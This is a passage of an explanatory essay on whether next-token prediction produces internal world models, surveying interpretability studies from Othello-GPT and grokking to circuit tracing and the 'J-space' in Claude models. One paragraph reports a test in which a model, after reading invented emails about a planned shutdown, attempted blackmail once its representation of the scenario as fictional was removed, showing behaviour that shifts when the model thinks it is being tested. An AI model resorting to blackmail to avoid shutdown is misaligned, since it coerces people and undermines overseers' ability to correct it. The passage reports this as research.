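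The original set-up was therefore partly at fault, because its tokens did not show which positions were close together. When the researchers corrected this, the network represented Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces. Newton's forces appeared only when they removed most of the history. The network that represented ellipses also predicted more accurately, partly because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This fits poorly with Sutskever's idea that understanding should improve along with prediction, at least if Newton's model is the deeper one. But an ellipse is still a real and compact model of an orbit, and much better than a table of past positions.

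The evidence for the Newtonian network is also limited. Every orbit in this experiment had the same sun, so the network never had to infer a mass. The researchers also used only probes to look for forces, and didn't test whether the network uses those forces to predict positions.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A world model should let a network work out things it hasn't seen. If moving left from place 2 leads to place 1, then moving right from place 1 should lead back to place 2. Detkov and Thomson tested this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), using artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which a fixed rule connects the actions. In one world, two actions undo each other. In another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, and in a third, two actions in a row have the same effect as a third action. The networks trained on 95% of the moves, and the other 5% could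 be worked out from those moves and the rule.

When the training sequences gave the state after every action, transformers and several other kinds of network learned all the moves they had seen but did no better than chance on moves they hadn't. In the world where actions undo each other, larger transformers and longer training didn't help. In 64% of their errors, the networks gave the result that a different action would have had from the same state, as if the two actions were interchangeable, although the training data contradicted this almost everywhere.

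Detkov and Thomson then trained networks on the same sequences but hid the intermediate states from the input, so the networks had to combine two actions themselves. Average accuracy on the unseen moves rose to 96% for these three rules. But the networks never learned that repeating an action several times leads back to the start, and they had trouble with longer chains of inference. In worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, transformers were right on 95% of the moves that followed directly from the training data, 49% of those that depended on another inferred move, and 15% of those one step further away.

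The same thing happened when Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about families and successions. When the sentences named everyone involved, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models gave almost no correct answers to new questions about grandparents. When the sentences left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models got 73% right. That result is less impressive because such sentences almost state who the grandparent is. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to infer that Ines's child is Dana from the fact that Dana's parent is Ines.

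These worlds are much more arbitrary than the one people write about, and most of the networks were tiny. Both versions were also trained on prediction, so the difference came from how much of the situation the input showed directly. This may help explain Othello-GPT's success, since its transcripts never showed the board. Ordinary text describes the situation directly in some cases, but in others the reader has to infer it.

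### Many local rules

A network that predicts well without a single coherent model may instead combine many local rules, each useful in certain cases. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Karvonen and three other researchers, describes such rules in Othello-GPT. One is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule goes wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

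Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons, the individual units in a transformer's small sub-networks, that detected groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching one off lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5% in most of the layers where such neurons appear, so no single neuron determines the prediction. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely playable early in the game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contained a more general algorithm. They also suspected that it had enough spare capacity to memorize many rules.

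Language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3, on short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which parts affected the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network's layers then raise the probability of the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answer.

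One such neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. If another neuron favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a boost from both, and a few more rules could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this general kind. This method lies somewhere between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since it is neither a stored table of sums nor the column method that children learn. The models had to answer with no written working, so the result doesn't apply directly to models that write out their steps.

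A network can use many local rules and still have a world model. Readers of the Othello report pointed out that any fast parallel computation can look like many separate checks, even when it carries out an exact algorithm. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the effects of up to 60 moves, so it can't go through them one at a time. Its rules also produce the internal board that the editing experiments changed, and the network trained on random games passed the coherence tests almost perfectly. A large set of rules can therefore form a reliable model of a small world, if the rules cover enough cases and correct one another's mistakes.

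### Would a person do better?

A defender of the second premise can reply that people's models of the world are incomplete too. Someone who has lived in Manhattan for years might draw a poor map of it, misjudge distances and forget which streets are one-way, but we would still say they know the city. It seems unfair to expect a coherent map from a network when we don't expect one from people.

The detours test this reply better than the compression scores do, because they test what someone can do with an imperfect map. Drivers can see the streets around them, which the taxi models couldn't, so a fairer comparison is a person giving directions by phone. If the driver said he had turned east instead of north, a person who knows the area would probably suggest a way back, even if it wasn't the shortest. The model trained on shortest routes usually failed after one such turn and started giving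 directions along streets that don't exist. Vafa and colleagues didn't test people, so the comparison is a guess, but an incomplete map alone doesn't seem to explain such a sudden failure.

The reply works much better for the model trained on random walks. Its map also had errors, but 97% of its routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced at random, and few people giving directions over the phone could do as well. It is hard to say which of these models is more like one trained on ordinary text. Most writing has a goal, as a taxi ride has a destination, but people also write about mistakes and how they recovered from them.

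## What has been found inside large language models?

Nobody can compute the whole latent state behind ordinary text, so researchers study large language models in two main ways. Some choose one part of that state that they can label, then train a probe to find it in the model. Others pick out patterns of activity without labels, then work out what each pattern responds to. Both approaches have found more than records of which words follow which. In several cases, changing what they found also changed the model's answers as expected.

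### Places and dates

Articles about Marseille don't often give its latitude, but they may mention the sea, Toulon or the train from Paris. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, had learned locations and dates from text. They ran the names of places and of dated things, such as songs and films, through the models and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes by a method called ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimize

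‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is the activation vector for one name, and the matching row of Y is the true latitude and longitude, or the true date. The second term penalizes large weights, which helps keep the probe from fitting patterns that hold only for the training names. The coordinates predicted for names left out of training formed a recognizable map.

A probe could draw such a map from fairly coarse information. If the activations recorded only which country a city is in, the probe could put every French city near the middle of France, and errors of a few hundred kilometres would hardly show on a world map. Locating places within one country is a harder test, although the probe could similarly rely on information about which state or region they are in.

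A linear probe for dates also assumes that the date rises steadily along one direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) drops this assumption. It uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, and keeps half the names for testing. The new probe searches for several smooth functions of the date that can be read from the activations, and together they trace a curve in layer 16 of the smallest Llama 2 model. This gives a better idea of how the model arranges dates, but neither kind of probe can show that the model uses the arrangement to answer questions.

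Probes also find only what a researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem. They are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers then work out what each direction represents by looking at the texts that activate it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that Anthropic researchers found this way in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, even when the text described the bridge without naming it. Only that bridge produced the feature's highest values. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the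 output, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence about what it does when the model reads ordinary text.

### Who believes what in a story

Keeping track of what a character knows often helps to predict what the character will do next. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories in which someone has a false belief. As Millière and Buckner recount, Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds, but Ullman found that it did much worse when the stories were changed slightly. GPT-3 is long outdated, but newer models were probably also trained on the classic versions of these tests, so a good score on them could come from memorization.

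In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how a model arrives at its answers. They gave Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model, simple stories in which two characters each do something to a different object. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

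1. As it reads the story, it labels the characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear. Bob is the first character and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", its activations store the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the label for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention looks back for the place in the story where those two labels occur together, and retrieves the label "first drink".
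4. Attention then uses that label to look back for the word "beer" itself, which becomes the answer.

If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model forms another label linking the two characters. It uses this label to retrieve what Bob did and add it to what Carla believes.

The researchers tested these steps by copying activity from the model's run on another story into its run on the original. Suppose the second drink is coffee in the original story and tea in the other. If the copied activity contains only the label "second drink", the model should answer "coffee". If it contains the word itself, the model should answer "tea". Copying from the middle layers led to the first answer and copying from later layers led to the second, as the four steps predict. The model therefore uses a representation of who believes what, at least in stories that follow one simple pattern. Matching labels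 would not be enough to follow characters in novels, who also lie, forget and guess.

### From Dallas to Austin

A language model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences about capitals. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, does both at once.

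A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers couldn't just follow the activity of the model's neurons. Instead, they trained a replacement model that imitates the neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they traced how the active features raised or lowered one another, discarded the weaker connections, and grouped related features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this method on an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing*.

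In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". The diagram also has a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

The replacement model only approximates the original. Each diagram includes error terms for what the features don't reproduce, and nobody can interpret these terms. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. The diagram is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and the team tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed much the same.

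In the most direct test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer.

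Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their diagrams cover a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that the model can make a two-step inference without writing down the first step, but it does not show how often the model does this.

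### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token at a time, so it might not choose the rhyme for a couplet until it reaches the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by activating features for making a comparison, which helped to produce "like", a word that sets up the ending "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at any other token had no effect.

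They then activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model wrote a line that ended with the chosen word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

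Representing such plans can help a model predict verse written by people. A poet who means to end a line on "rabbit" is more likely to write "like a" halfway through it, so a good guess about the ending also helps to predict the words before it. Like a board position, the poet's intended rhyme is a latent state, although a far less certain one.

### How the model adds, and how it explains its adding

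When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One set estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This resembles the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

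The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. Nothing in the citation indicates that it involves addition, so the model has learned something more general than answers to written sums.

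The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. This explanation is partly right, since one set of features does use 6 and 9. But the diagram shows that the model roughly estimated the whole sum instead of carrying the 1. The team checked that the same features were active in this conversation as when the model was given only the sum.

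Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, while its explanations imitate those that people write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. The model may still have some grasp of addition, because people also give false accounts of their own thinking. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and mention experiments on "choice blindness", in which people explain choices they did not make.

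### Words the model is ready to use

Researchers have to work out the diagrams one prompt at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for a kind of representation they could recognize in any prompt. They wanted patterns of activity that make a model ready to use a particular word, now or later in the text. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

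A small change to the activation vector h at one layer also changes the vectors in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes these changes approximately. The team averaged it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for all t′ at or after t.

Averaging keeps the effects an activation usually has and removes those specific to one text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns vectors into scores for every token. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. It also gives each token its own direction at each layer, so they can look for a word in the activations or insert one.

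One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the one that fits the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is a more systematic test than the Dallas example, but the exchange often failed to produce the expected answer, even on the larger models.

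The animals had to be exchanged about 17% earlier in the model's layers than the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. This is evidence against a simpler explanation. The researchers defined the directions by their effect on the output, so the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and exchanging it for "ant" might just push the model towards "6". If so, exchanging the animals should take effect in the same layers as exchanging the numbers directly. Similarly, when calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

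The model can also use the same representation to answer different questions. When the team replaced its representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the swap worked in only 76, or 101 when the team doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In most failures, the original word had scored weakly before the swap, so the lens may have missed the representation the model was using.

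### When a representation is used

The researchers call the representations they found the J-space. It seems to hold about 25 active words at a time, many of them closely related, and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. They do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Dehaene and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the theory, describe the finding as a landmark but point out that the model largely lacks the activity that keeps circulating in the brain's workspace.

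The argument from prediction depends more on when the model uses these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. "Spanish" scored highly whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's representations. The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

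A probe would have found a representation of Spanish in all these tasks. A researcher who intervened on it only while the model was continuing the passage would have concluded that it served no purpose. The third premise of the argument, that the network uses its internal model to produce its output, may therefore be true of a representation in one task and false in another. The model kept writing in Spanish despite the intervention, so it must also have a second way of keeping track of the language.

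Next, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. Its predictions on ordinary documents changed much less. The ones that did change often depended on something the text implied but never stated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's Latin name. This fits the detective novel example, in which following the clues affects very few tokens. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, hardly changed either, so a good score doesn't require this kind of inference. On written mathematics problems, the model's performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

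Sutskever argued that a network learns about the process that produced a text. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read company emails, invented by researchers, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The words "fake" and "fictional" scored highly while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 runs after the removal, compared with none of 180 before it. The model had represented the emails as invented and acted on that, though its post-training may have helped it to recognize tests.

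Anthropic's researchers did most of this work on Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the J-space findings on a model with public weights. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. Its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some readings from later layers. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and they warn that a model could plan something harmful without the lens revealing it.

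Even when its output is clear, the lens gives only a list of words. It could show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together without showing how the model connects them. In the story about Bob and Carla, it might show "beer" and "coffee", but not which one Bob believes is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues could work that out only by tracing the labels that link each drink to a character.

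## Is the prediction objective what creates these structures?

The prediction objective is only one possible cause of a structure found inside a trained network. Training data also matters, since random games of Othello produced a much more coherent internal board than championship games did. So does the network's design, since the orbit model represented forces only when researchers hid most of the history from it. Post-training may also have contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's choosing rhymes in advance, because the model had been through both pretraining and post-training. To find out what the objective contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest the same, or look at how it changes the weights during training.

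### How later tokens shape earlier activations

Training a network to predict the next token can also teach it to compute information that helps only with later tokens. Attention lets later positions use the activations at earlier ones, so a poor prediction late in a text can lead training to change what the network computes near the beginning.

Suppose ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j. The network uses the same weights at every position, but imagine a separate copy of them, θᵢ, for each position i. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is then

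total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j at or after i.

The terms with j = i come from the immediate next token, and the rest come from later tokens. With five positions, there are five terms of the first kind and ten of the second.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes three ways training can produce a feature at a given position. In direct learning, the feature helps predict the next token. In pre-caching, it helps predict later tokens, because later positions can access it through attention. In circuit sharing, the feature is useful at another position and also appears here because both positions use the same weights.

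Rofin and colleagues tested this on a task where the first half of each sequence is random and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. While reading the first half, a network should record which tokens come straight after an "A", although this can't help it predict the next random token. They blocked pre-caching by cutting the gradients that run from later losses to earlier positions, a method called myopic training. The two-layer networks then failed to learn the task.

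They also used the three routes to explain how Othello-GPT represents the board. Many tiles don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes can still read these tiles, but less accurately than the tiles that do. They retrained the network with the same random seed and the same order of games, and measured how far each route pushed the network towards its final representation of each tile. Positive numbers in the table mean a push towards that representation, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

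| Route | Tiles that affect the next move | Tiles that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

Direct learning has a clear effect only on how the network represents tiles that affect the next move, while circuit sharing clearly helps it represent both kinds of tile. The representation of tiles that don't affect the next move comes mostly from circuit sharing. This helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to group together different boards that allow the same moves.

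### Does a network prepare for later tokens?

A network's activations may help to predict words further ahead because training put information there for those later words, or because the information that helps to predict the next word is also useful for later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" for the first possibility and called the second "breadcrumbs". They compared ordinary and myopic training to find out which explanation fits better.

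The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each position the network receives a random number x and usually just has to repeat it. Occasionally it has to output the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine when the number appeared. A two-layer transformer learned to compute the sines in advance even when a sum was due at only 1% of positions, which gave any given sine a 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

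On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on 64-token web passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't see earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit of seeing them. Pre-caching mattered more when they further trained larger models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

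Rofin and colleagues found a bigger effect in tiny networks trained on simple children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Scale therefore can't fully explain how much pre-caching matters. Probes could read parts of speech and other grammatical features about equally well with either kind of training. But pre-caching helped the ordinary network represent how far into a story a passage came, which suggests that it matters more for the larger structure of a text than for its grammar.

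Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2, a Google language model, and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. They also fitted linear maps that predicted tokens several positions ahead from the model's activations. These maps relied less on the features with relatively large effects on later tokens, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The result is an average across the model's features, so it doesn't rule out planning in particular cases, such as Claude's rhymes.

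### Memorizing first and generalizing later

Even if the objective can produce a useful structure, training might stop at a worse solution that fits the training data equally well. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 is one full turn plus 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

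The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

The network had learned to place each number on a circle. On the simplest such circle, 100 lies 100/113 of the way round and 50 lies 50/113 of the way round, so adding the two angles gives the position of 37. For numbers a and b, the network scores each possible answer c by

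cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

and k is the number of times that counting through all 113 numbers goes round the circle. The score is highest when c is the right answer, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore added the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which agree only on the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the computation. Removing the directions for these five circles raised the network's loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer equal probability. When they instead removed all the other frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%.

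Checking the five circles throughout training showed three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs without using the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to rely on the circles for the training pairs, but what it had memorized still spoiled its answers to new ones. Then, up to about 14,000 passes, the memorized part faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped, well after the general solution had formed.

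The loss can't explain this change by itself. Once the network had memorized the training pairs, its loss on them was already close to zero, so the general solution could hardly lower it. The change came from weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the circles because they need smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't generalize in this way without weight decay or some other method of discouraging complicated solutions.

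Later work on the same problem mostly agrees. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, in which weight decay removes the frequencies the solution doesn't need. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), weight decay acts as a threshold that determines whether the circular structure forms. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites cases of grokking without weight decay, so other features of training can also favour a general solution.

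Language models, by contrast, usually have far too much training text to memorize. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough of the pairs, the loss on training pairs and new pairs fell together. With that much data, a general rule is also the easiest way to lower the training loss. But a large corpus still contains many rare facts and unusual situations with only a few examples each, and a model could reduce its loss on those by memorizing them.

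### More data or more varied data

Adding more sums gives a network more data about one problem. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues instead varied the number of problems. Each training sequence gave a transformer inputs and outputs connected by a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict the next output. The researchers generated new inputs throughout training but drew the rules from a fixed list.

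When the list of rules was short, the transformer made predictions using only the rules on it and did badly on new ones. When the list was long enough, it could infer a new rule from the examples it was given. However long the list, the lowest possible loss on the training data belongs to a predictor that uses only the listed rules, so the networks that generalized did so by missing that minimum. As in modular addition, something other than the loss favoured the general solution, but here whether the network found it depended on the variety of the data.

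This supports Sutskever's emphasis on diverse text but complicates his argument. If a network generalizes because it can't fit its training data perfectly, a larger network that fits the data better won't necessarily generalize better.

### A path that next-token training fails to find

A well-known objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this objection concerns how a model uses its predictions, and that software could check for mistakes and backtrack. They describe a worse problem, in which training fails to produce a good next-token predictor.

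The task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star. Suppose one arm leads from node 7 to 12, 40 and 3, and another leads from 7 to 25, 61 and 88. The network receives the start (7), the goal (88) and a randomly ordered list of all the connections, and has to write "7, 25, 61, 88". The easy method is to work backwards from 88 to 7 and then reverse the path.

During training, however, the network's input always includes the correct path up to the token it has to predict. It can predict 61 just by finding the connection that starts at 25, and 88 by finding the one that starts at 61, without using the goal in either step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

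Only the choice between 12 and 25 requires looking ahead. Once the network has learned the cheat, its loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so they no longer provide a useful gradient. The network then has to learn the whole backward search from the choice between 12 and 25 alone, and getting any step of the search wrong makes the answer useless. If the search had five steps with ten possibilities for each, only one of the 100,000 combinations might work, and nearly correct combinations would not lower the loss.

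Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a network of a different design. All three fitted the 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was no better than choosing an arm at random, about 20% with five arms. To check that the networks were using the cheat, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. In most of these tests, the networks followed that node's arm to its end nearly every time, even if it was the wrong one.

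Two changes helped. When the networks had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those that started from random weights learned the task. When the researchers replaced the correct path in the input with meaningless symbols, so that there was nothing to copy from, most networks couldn't fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new examples. The networks' design therefore didn't prevent them from learning the task, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to next-token training.

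These networks are a problem for the second premise, that training finds a model of the source. They aren't examples of perfect prediction without such a model, because they predicted one token in each path badly. Othello-GPT had no equivalent cheat, because the previous move didn't reveal which moves were legal. Ordinary text probably contains both kinds of case. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, but haven't tested, that a network might learn to write an ending that follows from the earlier events of a story without learning to plan those events to lead to it. Such a network would be better at naming the culprit in a detective novel than at planting the clues.

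### Predicting more than the next token

If next-token training rewards shortcuts, training a network to predict more than the next token might remove some of them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a small second network during training, which learns to predict the transformer's next activation vector from the current vector and the next token. If both networks predict perfectly, the current vector gives the probabilities for the next token, the vector and that token together give the next vector, and so on through the rest of the text. Each vector must then be a belief state, meaning that it contains all the information from the earlier text needed to predict the rest. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this.

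On star graphs with up to seven arms, this method solved nearly every new example. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 58.7%. The benefit was much smaller for language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Their average score on eight standard tests rose from 58.82% to 59.21%, and their next-token loss became slightly worse, by about 0.03 nats. In these experiments, the extra objective improved planning on puzzles without improving next-token prediction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that next-token loss measures planning ability.

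A simpler approach is to make the network predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes a network represent different histories more similarly when they lead to the same future. But it can teach false connections. In one small example, the only routes were A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both led to E, learning to predict two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred. The team reduced this problem by also training the network to match the activations it would have after following the real route.

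Zhong and colleagues tested this on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. With random detours at 1% of turns, 69.2% of routes were valid after ordinary training and 73.3% after training with their method. In the experiments with next-activation prediction, the networks trained on random walks through the same streets. Even with detours at 75% of turns, ordinary next-token training produced valid routes 85% of the time, and next-activation prediction raised this to 95%. The random walks also provided many more routes, and the training differed in other ways, but the large difference between the two sets of results suggests that the training routes mattered more than the objective.

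### What reinforcement learning adds

Some of the structures found in language models can't come from post-training. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of places and dates came from Llama 2 base models, and the small Othello and chess networks were trained only to predict moves. For the belief tracking in Llama 3 70B Instruct and the two-step inferences in Claude, the published experiments don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. That would require running the same interventions on the base versions.

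Researchers have made such comparisons for problem solving. Suppose a base model solves a difficult mathematics problem in 1% of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, the model will look far more capable on a test that allows one attempt, although the base model could already produce correct solutions.

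In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared openly available models in this way. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made solutions from pretraining more likely, while somewhat reducing their variety. However, a base model can also reach a right answer by luck, and a person who gets one attempt benefits a great deal from the improvement.

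*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reached a different conclusion after training a small model by reinforcement learning for much longer. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the comparison wasn't with pretraining alone. But the result does show that further reinforcement learning can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

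Reinforcement learning also avoids one weakness of next-token training, because the model has no correct solution in its input to copy. But a reward for the whole answer gives little guidance about which step went wrong, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. So what the model learned in pretraining still matters. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and others, which found that networks with better world models can gain more from post-training.

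Outside researchers can't measure how much each training stage contributed in the leading closed models of 2026, because the developers don't release the base versions. These models may also have had much more reinforcement learning than the ones in the 2025 comparisons.

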